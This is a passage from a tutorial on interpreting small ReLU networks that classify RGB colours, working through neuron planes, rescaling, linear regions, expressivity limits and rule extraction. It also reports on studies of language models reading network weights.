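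Even a correct difference does not show how informative a channel is. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an example in which one input contains a signal plus a disturbance and the other contains only the disturbance. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, with weights of 1 and −1. The second input carries no information about the signal, yet its weight is just as large. A colour version would use greys of varying brightness, each with a varying amount of red added. R − G gives the amount of added red, while G alone gives only the brightness of the original grey.

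### A class that never wins

Günther's last three test colours are a reason to add more names. Suppose we add a ninth colour to the training set, middle grey (½, ½, ½), with its own class. Its centred channels are all zero, so least squares gives the grey class three weights of zero and a bias of 1/9. The corner classes keep their weights, and their centred bias drops from 1/8 to 1/9.

Grey now scores 1/9 for every colour. For any colour other than the exact centre, the nearest corner's class scores more because its bracketed sum is positive. At the centre, all nine classes tie, so grey never wins outright, even on its only training colour. ESL Notes' *Linear Regression of an Indicator Matrix* describes this effect, called masking, in which regression completely misses a class that lies between others. Orange lies between red and yellow in the same way, so an orange class in Günther's exercise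 could be masked too.

A network without a hidden layer can represent grey, even with the row of zeros. Raising the grey bias by 0.1 creates a grey region, an eight-sided solid around the centre containing the colours whose red, green and blue values differ from ½ by a total of less than 0.4. The network then labels all nine training colours correctly. Least squares does not find weights that do this, but softmax training would, because its error approaches zero only if every training colour gets the right label.

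Least squares can also put a boundary in the wrong place. Suppose colours are spread evenly through the cube and labelled "high red" for R above 0.3 and "low red" otherwise. The plane R = 0.3 separates these classes perfectly, but least squares puts the boundary at R = 0.34. Bishop and Bishop explain that squared error penalises a score for overshooting its target, so colours far from the boundary shift it even when they are already classified correctly. A strange number in the exercise's printout could therefore come from the training rule rather than from Günther's colour names.

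### Why "coloured" needs more than one plane

Some tasks are impossible for this kind of network, however it is trained, because each class region must be convex. A straight line between any two colours in a convex region stays inside that region.

The proof takes a few lines. Let P and Q be two colours with the same label, say yellow, and let X be a colour on the line between them, so that X = tP + (1 − t)Q for some t between 0 and 1. Every score is a weighted sum plus a bias, so the score of X is the same mixture of the scores of P and Q:

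yellow(X) = t × yellow(P) + (1 − t) × yellow(Q)

The same equation holds for red and every other class. Yellow has the highest score at P and at Q, so its mixture is higher than any other class's. X is therefore yellow as well.

For colour names this restriction may not be severe. Jäger (2009), in *Natural color categories are convex sets*, analysed naming data from the World Color Survey and found support for the idea that colour categories are convex in all languages. He used CIELab, a colour space designed so that equal distances correspond to roughly equal visible differences. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, note that a convex region stays convex when the space is stretched, shifted or rotated. But converting RGB to CIELab also bends the space, so a category that is convex in CIELab need not be convex in the colour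 cube.

The "coloured" region is not convex in either space, because it surrounds the greys. Red (1, 0, 0) and cyan (0, 1, 1) are both coloured, but the point halfway between them is the middle grey (½, ½, ½). A network with no hidden layer and one score for "coloured" against "grey" has a single plane as its boundary, so it cannot classify all three points correctly. The University of Washington's *Lecture 3*, on linear classifiers, includes a two-dimensional version of the same problem, in which one class is a ring and the other is everything else.

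Any single plane that labels the middle grey correctly mislabels at least half of the colours that count as coloured. Every colour has a mirror image on the other side of the middle grey, found by replacing each channel with 1 minus its value. The two have the same chroma, so if one is coloured, so is the other. Their scores average to the score of the middle grey, so if that score is on the grey side of the boundary, at least one of theirs must be too.

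Least squares on the whole cube avoids those errors by classifying every colour, including the greys, as "coloured". Because of the mirror symmetry, being coloured has no correlation with any single channel, so all three weights are zero. With a chroma threshold of 0.2, the constant output is right for about 90% of the cube, but the three zeros in the printout show that the network does not use its inputs.

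A network with more outputs can do the same task without a hidden layer. One such network has six coloured classes, with the scores R − G, R − B, G − R, G − B, B − R and B − G, and a grey class with a constant score of 0.2. The highest of the six coloured scores always equals the chroma, so the network outputs grey exactly when chroma is below 0.2. All seven classes occupy convex regions of RGB space, and each coloured class covers one sixth of the hue circle. For example, R − B is the highest coloured score from red to yellow.

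If a program then replaces the six names with "coloured", it reproduces the chroma rule. This is consistent with the proof because, as Tětková and colleagues point out, joining convex regions does not always produce a convex region. The program joins the regions after the network has picked its highest score. The network needs hidden neurons for a single score to separate grey from coloured, and the example network uses three.

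## Reading each hidden neuron as a plane through the colour cube

A hidden neuron adds up weighted channel values and a bias, just as each class output does in a network with no hidden layer. The colours for which this total is zero lie on a plane. With ReLU, the neuron is on for colours on one side of the plane and off for the rest, so a person can read a neuron by locating its plane and working out which side is on.

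### One neuron, step by step

The neuron from the first worked example has weights of 2, −1 and −1 and a bias of −0.5. Its plane is

2R − G − B − 0.5 = 0

The weights give the direction the plane faces. The arrow (2, −1, −1) in the colour cube is at right angles to the plane and points to the on side, towards more red and less green and blue. Moving a colour parallel to the plane leaves the total unchanged. Adding the same amount to all three channels also leaves it unchanged, because 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so this plane runs parallel to the grey axis. Lightening a grey would raise the total if the weights had a positive sum and lower it if the sum were negative.

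The bias sets the plane's position. With a bias of zero, this plane would contain the whole grey axis. The bias of −0.5 moves it towards red, so it crosses the edge from black to red at R = 0.25. The neuron is off for the stored colour (63, 0, 0) and on for (64, 0, 0).

In *GINN*, Darlow and Storkey (2018) drew these boundaries while a network was learning which pixels of a picture were black and which were white. Its two inputs were a pixel's coordinates, so the boundary of each neuron in the first hidden layer was a straight line across the picture. Changing the bias slid the line without turning it, and changing the weights altered its slope. The lines mostly slid early in training and turned later.

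To find how far a colour is from the plane, divide the size of the total by the length of the arrow. Guan and Loew (2020), in *The estimation of training accuracy for two-layer neural networks on random datasets*, write this as

distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

Here w·x is the weighted sum, b is the bias and ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For this neuron, ‖w‖ = √(4 + 1 + 1), or about 2.45. The orange (1, 0.5, 0) has a total of 1, so it is 0.41 from the plane on the on side. Every grey has a total of −0.5 and is 0.20 from the plane on the off side. When the neuron is on, its value is the distance multiplied by ‖w‖. Scaling up the weights and bias by the same factor makes the value rise more steeply but doesn't move the plane.

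The last check is whether the plane cuts the cube. The test for dead neurons already uses the largest total, which is the bias plus the positive weights. The smallest total is the bias plus the negative weights. The table shows three possible biases for the same weights.

| Bias | Smallest total (at cyan) | Largest total (at red) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −2.5 | 1.5 | The plane cuts the cube |
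| 2.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | Always on |
| −2.5 | −4.5 | −0.5 | Dead |

An always-on neuron adds no bend to the score, so its formula can be merged into the output's. In the two-neuron network for the orange class, the first neuron's total never falls below zero, so it can be merged too. The score then becomes −R + 4G − 3B minus the other neuron's value, which is easier to read than the original.

A plane can also cut off a tiny corner of the cube. With a bias of −1.9, the neuron above would be on for only 1,729 of the 16.8 million 8-bit colours, all close to pure red. The test for dead neurons would not flag it, but a random sample of 1,000 colours would probably include none that turn it on.

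Proving that a neuron is dead is easy here because the neuron receives the colour directly. In a deeper network, one first has to work out which values the earlier neurons can produce. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tests AI agents on this problem, using networks with 3 hidden layers at the easiest level and up to 24 at the hardest. The problem is one of eight network-compression tasks, on which the five models tested averaged between 0.18 and 0.24 out of 1.

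### Sigmoid and tanh neurons

A sigmoid neuron also has a plane, found in the same way, but its value there is 0.5. A tanh neuron follows a similar S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, and its value on the plane is 0. Neither has a side where its value stays at 0. With the weights above, a tanh neuron gives 0.76 for the orange and −0.46 for any grey, so it affects the score for both.

The size of the weights matters more for these neurons. Multiplying all the weights and the bias by ten lowers the sigmoid's value for greys from 0.38 to 0.007 and raises its value for the orange from 0.73 to almost 1. The gradual slope becomes nearly a step, and changing the output weight cannot undo this. Darlow and Storkey say that the smooth surfaces of sigmoid networks were very hard to decompose, even with few layers.

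With tanh, the signs of a neuron's weights can also be misleading. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of its weights, bias and output weight leaves the network's score unchanged. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, used this to test how OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra reads small tanh networks. They reordered the hidden neurons in two networks and reversed the signs of half of them. The model's estimate of the main relationship barely changed, going from 2.35 to 2.44 in one network and from 1.72 to 1.71 in the other. This suggests that the model was working out the function rather than matching a pattern of numbers.

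### The example network as found

The example network was built by hand rather than trained. It has three inputs, three hidden ReLU neurons and one output. A positive output means "coloured".

| Neuron | Weight on R | Weight on G | Weight on B | Bias | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0.25 |

The output bias is −0.2.

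In this table, neuron 3's weights are eight times as large as neuron 1's, but that alone doesn't justify calling neuron 3 a powerful green detector and neuron 1 a faint blue one. According to *Visualizing Weights*, researchers usually choose which connections to study in a large network by looking for the largest weights, although nobody knows how much the many small weights matter. Here, that method would select neuron 3 first.

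The planes do not support that ranking. Each neuron has a bias of zero and weights that add up to zero, so all three planes contain the grey axis, and each divides the cube into equal halves. Neuron 1 is on where blue exceeds red, neuron 2 where red exceeds green, and neuron 3 where green exceeds blue.

### Rescaling the neurons

To compare the neurons' strengths, we can use a property of ReLU. For any positive number c,

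ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z)

If z is positive, both sides equal cz. If z is negative or zero, both sides are zero. A positive factor shared by all of a neuron's weights and its bias can therefore move outside the ReLU and into the output weight:

2 × ReLU(−0.5R + 0.5B) = 2 × 0.5 × ReLU(B − R) = ReLU(B − R)

0.5 × ReLU(2R − 2G) = 0.5 × 2 × ReLU(R − G) = ReLU(R − G)

0.25 × ReLU(4G − 4B) = 0.25 × 4 × ReLU(G − B) = ReLU(G − B)

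The whole network is now

s = ReLU(B − R) + ReLU(R − G) + ReLU(G − B) − 0.2

After rescaling, all three output weights are 1. The neuron with the largest raw input weights has no more influence than the others, because its small raw output weight exactly cancels them. The raw hidden values are equally misleading, since neuron 1 never exceeds 0.5 and neuron 3 reaches 4, yet each can add at most 1 to the score.

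Multiplying a neuron's ‖w‖ by the size of its output weight gives the amount the score changes per unit of distance from the plane, so neurons can be compared without rewriting them. The product is about 0.71 × 2 for neuron 1, 2.83 × 0.5 for neuron 2 and 5.66 × 0.25 for neuron 3, or 1.41 in each case.

When a neuron is rescaled, its bias has to be divided by the same factor as its weights. For example, ReLU(4G − 4B − 1) is 4 × ReLU(G − B − 0.25). The factor also has to be positive. ReLU(G − R) is not −ReLU(R − G), since these neurons are on in opposite halves of the cube. A negative output weight therefore has to stay negative.

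In a network with several outputs, a hidden neuron has a separate output weight for each class, and a single scaling factor usually can't make them all 1. It is then simpler to scale every neuron so that ‖w‖ is 1 and compare the output weights.

Penalising squared weights during training would tend to even out the raw table. For a neuron with no bias, the penalty is lowest when ‖w‖ equals the size of the output weight. The squared weights found for neuron 3 add up to about 32.1, but weights of 0.84 and −0.84 with an output weight of 1.19 would have the same effect, with a total of 2.8. Without such a penalty, the labels give no reason to prefer one scale over another.

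### What turns each neuron on

The rescaled neurons have these values at the six coloured corners of the cube and at a middle grey:

| Colour | (R, G, B) | B − R neuron | R − G neuron | G − B neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Yellow | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Green | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cyan | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Magenta | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
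| Grey | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The R − G neuron fires for red and magenta, the G − B neuron for yellow and green, and the B − R neuron for cyan and blue. Exactly one neuron is on at each coloured corner, but two can be on elsewhere in the cube. For orange (1, 0.5, 0), the R − G and G − B neurons both have the value 0.5. The three values always add up to the colour's chroma, and the output bias sets the chroma threshold at 0.2.

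The table also shows why R − G is a better name than "red". The neuron is off for yellow, even though yellow has the maximum amount of red. It is fully on, with a value of 1, along the entire edge of the cube from red to magenta, whatever the amount of blue. It also has the same value for a dark red (0.2, 0, 0) and a pale pink (0.9, 0.7, 0.7), because R − G is 0.2 for both.

A neuron's input weights don't show how it affects the answer. Suppose the R − G neuron in the original table had an output weight of −0.5. Its plane and values would be the same, but it would count against "coloured", and pure red would score −1.2 and be labelled "grey". With an output weight of zero, the neuron would have no effect on the answer. It is best to call a neuron by its formula until one has read its output weight.

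Combining the input and output weights too soon causes a different problem. *Visualizing Weights* describes a technique called expanded weights, which multiplies the weights of successive layers together and ignores the nonlinear functions between them. For the example network, this gives

(B − R) + (R − G) + (G − B) = 0

All three channels appear to have no effect on the score. *Visualizing Weights* reports a similar cancellation in an image network, where one neuron detects the boundary between fine and coarse texture. Fine texture can raise or lower that neuron's value depending on where it is. These two effects cancel out in the expanded weights, so fine texture appears to have almost no influence.

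### Language models as readers of weights

In November 2026, several groups tested whether language models can do this kind of reading. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that GPT-6 Astra could read a small network's 17,253 weights and tell which game it had learned to play, without running any code. It was right for all four games. According to Honnibal's summary in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (2026), Astra also named the shape drawn by each of three image-generating networks. Honnibal objected that the original post presented these results alongside edits to full language models, for which Astra wrote and ran Python programs.

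Like colour classifiers, the game networks have the convenience of named inputs. Each input stands for one kind of object in one square of a grid. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, used three lines of Python to calculate the length of the vector of weights leaving each input and plotted the results as a heatmap. Breakout's paddle appears as a line along the bottom, so a person can recognise the game too.

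Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the test with Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Both named the game in all 12 attempts, but their accuracy fell to chance when the weights were shuffled. Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games of their own. Astra found where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked. It recognised Whac-A-Mole every time but wrongly described the player as hitting a mole by stepping on it. The network uses the "do nothing" action to hit a mole.

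Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, provided fewer clues. He trained image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters and gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight as text, rounded to three decimals, but no tools or class names. In some sessions he asked which dataset the network had learned from, and in others what the images showed and what each output meant.

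| Training images | Dataset named correctly | Classes named correctly, in the right position |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photos of animals and vehicles) | 2 of 2 networks | 10 of 10 for both networks |
| KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) | 0 of 2; both answers were MNIST, a set of handwritten digits | 0 of 10 for one network; no answer for the other |
| Cats and dogs | 1 of 2, at 35% confidence | — |
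| Fast food | 0 of 3; all answers were CIFAR-10 | — |
| SAT-6 (satellite images) | — | 0 of 6 for both networks |

A control experiment showed that the model's perfect score on CIFAR-10 depended partly on its memory of the standard class order. Ahmed renumbered the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network so that the vehicles were in unusual positions. The model correctly grouped outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 from the weights, but it named them according to the standard order, and all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted were wrong.

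The names could hardly have come from the output layer alone. In the example network, too, someone could swap the labels "grey" and "coloured" without changing any of the 16 parameters. To recover the meaning, a reader would have to trace the scores back to the colours that produce them.

Claude Opus 5.5 made little progress with that tracing, and two of its mistakes involved colour. In a 99.57% accurate satellite network, it identified a "dark green" feature that favoured output 4 and labelled that output "frog". The feature does respond to green, but it fires most on trees, which output 4 represents. The model also called a feature "blue" and treated it as evidence for "bird". When Ahmed ran the network on real images, that feature's value tended to fall as blueness rose, and it was highest on grassland and roads.

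Ahmed ran most of the tests only once, and following 125,000 weights by hand may be impossible for any reader. The simpler arithmetic was reliable. In three CIFAR-10 sessions, Ahmed checked 73 quoted items against the weights and found no mismatches.

Liu and Yang's networks are much closer in size to a colour classifier. The smallest had 11 inputs, eight hidden neurons and 105 parameters, and predicted deaths among simulated patients. For each network, Liu and Yang planted a known relationship in the data, such as a risk that rises once a laboratory value passes a threshold. Without tools, Astra recovered the relationship in all 6 attempts with 105 parameters, all 12 with 353, 5 of 6 with 1,217 and 4 of 6 with 3,457. The example network has 16 parameters, far fewer than the 1,217 at which Astra first failed.

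When Astra failed on the larger networks, it had usually approximated the network by its slope at one central point instead of doing the full calculation. This approximation fails badly on the example network, where the central point, middle grey, lies on all three planes. Adding red there raises the score, and so does removing red, so no single slope for red can be right in both directions.

When Astra had a tool for running calculations, it recovered the relationship in all 39 attempts, on networks with up to 38,401 parameters. It did equally well when the tool gave it only the network's predictions and hid the weights, because the planted relationships concern how outputs depend on inputs. Someone could discover the example network's chroma threshold the same way, by trying enough colours, but would still not know that the network compares the channels in three separate neurons.

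The way a network was made also affects how readable it is. Astra wrote a Breakout network without training for Takehi and colleagues, and only 815 of its 20,486 weights are non-zero. Networks trained on the same game have almost no zero weights. Goworek and colleagues had Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each translate a Breakout network written by Astra into a Python program without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The example network is also hand-built, and its exact zeros and matching pairs of weights make it easier to read than most trained colour classifiers would be.

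## Working out the colour regions from the planes

The planes of the hidden neurons cut the colour cube into linear regions, in which no neuron switches on or off. Each region has its own linear formula for the score, which gives the equation of any label boundary inside it. Working this out for every region and joining the results gives a complete description of the labels.

### The procedure

An activation pattern is the list of which hidden neurons are on and which are off for a given colour. For a network with one hidden layer, the work goes as follows:

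1. List the activation patterns that occur somewhere in the cube.
2. For each pattern, drop the neurons that are off, because they add nothing to the score.
3. Replace each remaining ReLU with its contents, multiply by the output weights and add everything up. This gives one linear formula for the region.
4. Find where in the region the formula changes sign (or, with several outputs, where the top two scores tie).
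5. Join the pieces from neighbouring regions.

Villani and Schoots (2023), in *Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow*, automated the first three steps for networks with several hidden layers. Each pattern gives one inequality per neuron, and linear programming, a standard technique, determines whether any input satisfies them all. Their program discards impossible patterns layer by layer, but its running time still grows exponentially with the number of neurons. It took nearly 100 seconds on a random network with six neurons in the first hidden layer, five in the second, and a third layer of fixed size.

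For a colour classifier, a shortcut is to run all 16.8 million 8-bit colours through the network and collect the patterns that appear. This misses any region too thin to contain one of these colours, but such a region can't affect their labels.

Checking a region's corners is enough for the fourth step, as in the test for dead neurons. If the score is positive at every corner, the whole region has one label.

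### Six wedges and one prism

The example network's three neurons are on where B > R, R > G and G > B, respectively. Three neurons have eight conceivable on/off patterns. All three can't be on together, because that would require B > R > G > B. All three are off only on the grey axis, because B ≤ R ≤ G ≤ B makes the channels equal. The other six patterns correspond to the six possible orders of the channels.

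Take the colours with R > G > B. Neuron 1 is off and drops out. Using the original weights of the other two, the score is

s = 0.5 × (2R − 2G) + 0.25 × (4G − 4B) − 0.2 = R − B − 0.2

Green cancels, so changing it has no effect as long as it stays between the other two channels. The remaining regions work the same way:

| Order of the channels | Neurons on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| R > G > B | 2 and 3 | R − B − 0.2 |
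| G > R > B | 3 | G − B − 0.2 |
| G > B > R | 1 and 3 | G − R − 0.2 |
| B > G > R | 1 | B − R − 0.2 |
| B > R > G | 1 and 2 | B − G − 0.2 |
| R > B > G | 2 | R − G − 0.2 |

The score in every row is the colour's chroma minus 0.2. This also holds on the grey axis, where chroma is 0 and the score is −0.2. This proves from the weights alone that the network outputs "coloured" exactly when chroma is above 0.2.

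The three planes share the grey axis, so the six regions are wedges around it. The wedge for R ≥ G ≥ B is a tetrahedron with corners at black, red, yellow and white, where the scores are −0.2, 0.8, 0.8 and −0.2. The boundary R − B = 0.2 cuts this wedge in a parallelogram with corners at (0.2, 0, 0), (0.2, 0.2, 0), (1, 1, 0.8) and (1, 0.8, 0.8). Each of the other wedges contains a matching piece, and together the six pieces form a six-sided prism around the grey axis. The prism's long edges lie on the neurons' planes, where two channels tie, because the formula can change only there. The grey region inside the prism takes up 10.4% of the cube. *Neural network polytopes (Colab notebook)* has interactive pictures of such regions in two and three dimensions.

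This network has six or seven linear regions, depending on the definition. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions in the literature. One counts every pattern that occurs, which gives seven here because it includes the all-off pattern on the grey axis. Another, used for the counts below, includes only patterns that fill some volume, which gives six.

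Training would rarely produce three planes that meet exactly along one line. Suppose each rescaled neuron had a bias of −0.01, so that the first became ReLU(B − R − 0.01). The planes would then enclose a thin three-sided tube around the grey axis, in which all three neurons are off. This seventh region contains only 7,108 of the 8-bit colours, all of which the network already labelled grey. The prism would grow only slightly, with three sides moving out to a chroma of 0.21 and the other three to 0.22. Someone who finds a thin region like this in a trained network should check whether it affects any labels before trying to explain it.

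### How many regions there can be

Suppose n planes already cut the cube and we add another. The old planes cross the new one in at most n lines, which divide it into at most 1 + n + C(n,2) pieces, where C(n,2) is the number of pairs among n things. Each piece splits one existing region in two. Starting with the uncut cube and adding the planes one at a time gives a maximum of

1 + n + C(n,2) + C(n,3)

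regions for n planes, where C(n,3) is the number of triples. This is the three-dimensional case of Zaslavsky's theorem, which *On the Expressive Power of Neural Networks* (2023) applies to networks with one hidden layer. The planes can reach the same maximum inside a bounded space such as the colour cube, according to *On the Number of Linear Functions Composing Deep Neural Network* (2020).

| Hidden neurons | Conceivable patterns (2ⁿ) | Most regions possible |
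|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 |
| 8 | 256 | 93 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 697 |

A person can work through 8 regions by hand. With 93, it makes sense to have a program produce the formulas and then look for similarities. With 697, even reading the list is tedious.

Planes in special positions give fewer regions. If all n planes contain the grey axis, as planes for hue boundaries do, they make only 2n wedges. Parallel planes make n + 1 slices. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two inputs, x and y, and two hidden neurons. The first neuron is on where x + y is above −1, and the second where it is above 0. The first is always on when the second is, so only three of the four on/off patterns occur.

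Published counts often cover only the regions that contain data. In *Finding Input Characterizations for Output Properties in ReLU Neural Networks*, Dingliwal, Pareek and Arora (2020) trained a network with 22 hidden neurons to predict diabetes. The training data produced 127 of the 4,194,304 conceivable on/off patterns of these neurons. The data set has only 768 patients, so the network may well have many more regions that contain none of them. A colour classifier's possible inputs can all be listed, so a count over them includes every region that contains a colour.

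Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting regions exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so there is almost certainly no fast method that works for all such networks. The difficulty comes from having many inputs. With three inputs, the maximum number of regions grows only with the cube of the number of neurons, and is 166,751 for 100 neurons.

### What a second hidden layer changes

A neuron in a second hidden layer receives the first layer's outputs instead of R, G and B. Within one first-layer region, those outputs are linear in the channels, so the boundary where the second-layer neuron switches on is flat. The boundary can bend where it crosses a first-layer plane, because the formula changes there. Sattelberg and colleagues drew these boundaries for a network that separates a disc from the ring around it. In their drawing, the first layer's boundaries are straight lines,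 and those of later layers bend only where they cross a boundary from an earlier layer.

The example network already contains such a surface. Passing its score through another ReLU would create a second-layer neuron, ReLU(chroma − 0.2), which switches on at the prism, a boundary that no single first-layer neuron can produce. The new neuron would also split each of the six wedges into an inner and an outer part, making 12 regions.

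The second layer can cut every first-layer region again, so the upper limits on the number of regions multiply. For layers of equal width, *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) gives the limit as the one-layer maximum raised to the power of the number of layers. For two layers of eight neurons this is 93 × 93 = 8,649, compared with 697 for the same 16 neurons in one layer. A particular network may have far fewer. A 2013 construction, described in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), shows only that some choice of weights for two layers of eight reaches 186 regions. Later work improved both the upper limit and this guaranteed number.

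Multiplying out also takes more steps with two layers and is easy to get wrong. Sattelberg and colleagues illustrate it with a network that has three neurons in each hidden layer and three outputs, treating one neuron in the first layer and two in the second as off. They give the input weights for the three outputs as (42, 0, 120), (20, 0, 27) and (336, 21, 0), which result from multiplying the weight tables entry by entry instead of as matrices. The correct weights are (189, 27, 90), (0, 0, 0) and (63, 9, 30), which are multiples of one another, as they must be when only one second-layer neuron is on. The chosen on/off pattern also can't occur, because the second layer has no negative weights and only positive biases, so its neurons are always on. Comparing the formula with the network's own output for one input from each region catches both kinds of mistake.

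### What one hidden layer cannot compute

Smith's "value" is the largest channel, max(R, G, B). A network with one hidden layer cannot compute value exactly, however many neurons it has, although it can exactly compute chroma, which looks more complicated.

The reason is the shape of the creases, the places where a function's formula changes. The largest channel has a crease on the plane R = G, but only on the half where both channels are above B. On the other half B is the largest, so nothing changes when R overtakes G. A hidden neuron's crease runs along its whole plane and is equally sharp everywhere. Stargalla and colleagues show that when several neurons share a plane, their creases either cancel completely, as in ReLU(R − G) − ReLU(G − R) = R − G, or add up to a crease along the entire plane, so no combination leaves a crease on only half of it.

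Chroma doesn't have this problem because it is the largest channel minus the smallest, and the smallest channel has a crease on the other half of the plane R = G. The subtraction joins the two halves into one crease that is equally sharp along the whole plane. The same happens at G = B and B = R, so three neurons are enough.

With a second hidden layer, value becomes easy. Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum of Six Numbers*, uses the identity

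max(s, t) = t + ReLU(s − t)

which a network can apply to two channels first and then to the result and the third channel. Channel values are never negative, so ReLU passes them on unchanged:

h₁ = ReLU(R − G), h₂ = ReLU(G), h₃ = ReLU(B)

k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃), k₂ = ReLU(h₃)

s = k₁ + k₂

Here h₁ + h₂ is the larger of R and G, and the score s is the largest of all three channels. For (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), the first layer gives 0, 0.5 and 0.9, the second gives 0 and 0.9, and the score is 0.9.

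*Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, October 2026) proves that two hidden layers are enough for every function a ReLU network of any depth can compute, with any number of inputs. The paper credits Mukherjee and Basu with proving that one layer can't compute the maximum of three numbers. An older result already guaranteed that two layers are enough for a colour classifier, because a colour classifier has only three inputs. But using few layers can take many neurons. Myrisiotis' two-layer network for the maximum of six numbers has 17 neurons in the first layer and 41 in the second, and would be much harder to read than three layers of pairwise comparisons.

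A classifier doesn't always need the exact function, because only the sign of its score matters. Suppose a colour counts as "dark" if every channel is at most 0.3. One hidden layer can do this with

s = ReLU(R − 0.3) + ReLU(G − 0.3) + ReLU(B − 0.3)

The score is zero for dark colours and positive for all others. It differs from max(R, G, B) − 0.3, but gives the right label everywhere if zero counts as dark. The creases run along whole planes, including parts where the label doesn't change. For example, the plane R = 0.3 continues through colours with plenty of green, where the score is positive on both sides. The three planes divide RGB space into eight regions, and "dark" is the one in which every neuron is off.

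An output bias of −0.001 can be added to give dark colours a negative score. This doesn't change any 8-bit label, because 0.3 lies halfway between the stored values 76 and 77 and the smallest positive score is about 0.002.

### From regions to rules

A list of regions and formulas is exact but can be hard to understand. A decision tree can organise it as a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a formula. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) builds such a tree by following the activation patterns. For the example network, the questions would be whether R > G, G > B and B > R. The answers sort the three channels, and the formula at the end subtracts the smallest from the largest.

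In *Logic interpretations of ANN partition cells*, Schmitt (2024) turned regions, which he calls partition cells, into logical rules. His networks have one ReLU layer and take products of the attributes as inputs, rather than the attributes themselves. With red, green and blue as attributes, there would be eight products, one for each corner of the cube. The product for red is R(1 − G)(1 − B), which is 1 at the red corner and 0 at the other seven. In each region, the score is a weighted sum of the eight products. Schmitt scales the weights to run from 0 to 1 and writes them in binary. Each binary digit marks a set of corners, which translates into a logical rule.

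The example network takes plain RGB values, but we can convert its formulas by giving each corner the formula's value there. For R − B − 0.2, this gives red and yellow a weight of 0.8, blue and cyan −1.2, and the other four corners −0.2. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, the weights are 1, 0 and 0.5. The first binary digit marks red and yellow, the corners where red is on and blue is off. The second marks the corners where red and blue are both on or both off. The network's answer in this region is therefore "coloured" if

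[red and not blue] + ½ × [red and blue alike] > 0.6

where the first bracket stands for R(1 − B) and the second for RB + (1 − R)(1 − B). Multiplied out, the left side is ½ + ½(R − B), so the rule is exactly R − B > 0.2. It is correct but longer than the formula it came from. Logical rules suit attributes that are naturally high or low better than they suit comparisons between channels.

Schmitt tested the method on 1,220 banknotes, half of them authentic, using four measurements from an image of each note. A network with three hidden neurons classified all of them correctly, and only four of the eight possible on-off patterns occurred. He took his rules from the pattern in which only the second neuron is on. The rule from the first binary digit, that a note is authentic if all four measurements are low, was 78% accurate. Adding the second digit raised the accuracy to 84%, and adding the third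 raised it to 98%.

His table of patterns contains an even simpler rule. The second neuron was on for all 610 authentic notes and for only one of the forgeries, so its state alone correctly classifies 1,219 of the 1,220 notes. The logical rules describe the same neuron with rounded weights, which makes them somewhat less accurate. All these figures are for the notes used in training.

In a follow-up paper, *Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks*, Schmitt (2026) looked for rules that apply in several regions at once. He trained a network with five hidden neurons to predict whether people would donate blood, and it was 74% accurate on 356 people. Five regions contained 305 of these people. Four rules covered all five regions, and each was at least 70% accurate on the people it applied to.

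The regions shared few rules, since three of the four rules apply in only one region each. The fourth covers 180 people in three regions and is the easiest to state. It predicts that a person will donate if they last gave recently, have given often and in large total amounts, and first gave not long ago. Its predictions of a donation were always correct, but it identified only 9% of the donors. Its overall accuracy was 70%, but these figures imply that about two thirds of the 180 people did not donate, so always predicting "no" would have been almost as accurate. The method also needs 2ⁿ inputs for n attributes, which is manageable for three colour channels but not for data with many attributes.

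Training can affect how well a network's regions match a rule. Picchiotti and Gori (2021), in *Clustering-Based Interpretation of Deep ReLU Network*, trained a network with hidden layers of four and two neurons on the rule "(A and C) or (B and not C)", with seven irrelevant inputs. With a penalty on the neurons' outputs, the network used three activation patterns: one for "no", one for "A and C" and one for "B and not C". Without the penalty, it used eight, one for each combination of A, B and C. Both versions solved the task, but only the one trained with the penalty had regions that corresponded to the parts of the rule.

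When there are too many regions to read, another option is to merge them. *REALM* (2026) groups regions into a few larger ones in which the network is approximately linear. That helps when neighbouring formulas are nearly the same, but it wouldn't find the chroma rule, because the six formulas in the example network have very different slopes. Those of opposite wedges, such as R − B − 0.2 and B − R − 0.2, have exactly opposite slopes. A person reading down the table can see that one rule covers all six, because each formula subtracts the smallest channel from the largest.

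## Recording and switching off hidden neurons
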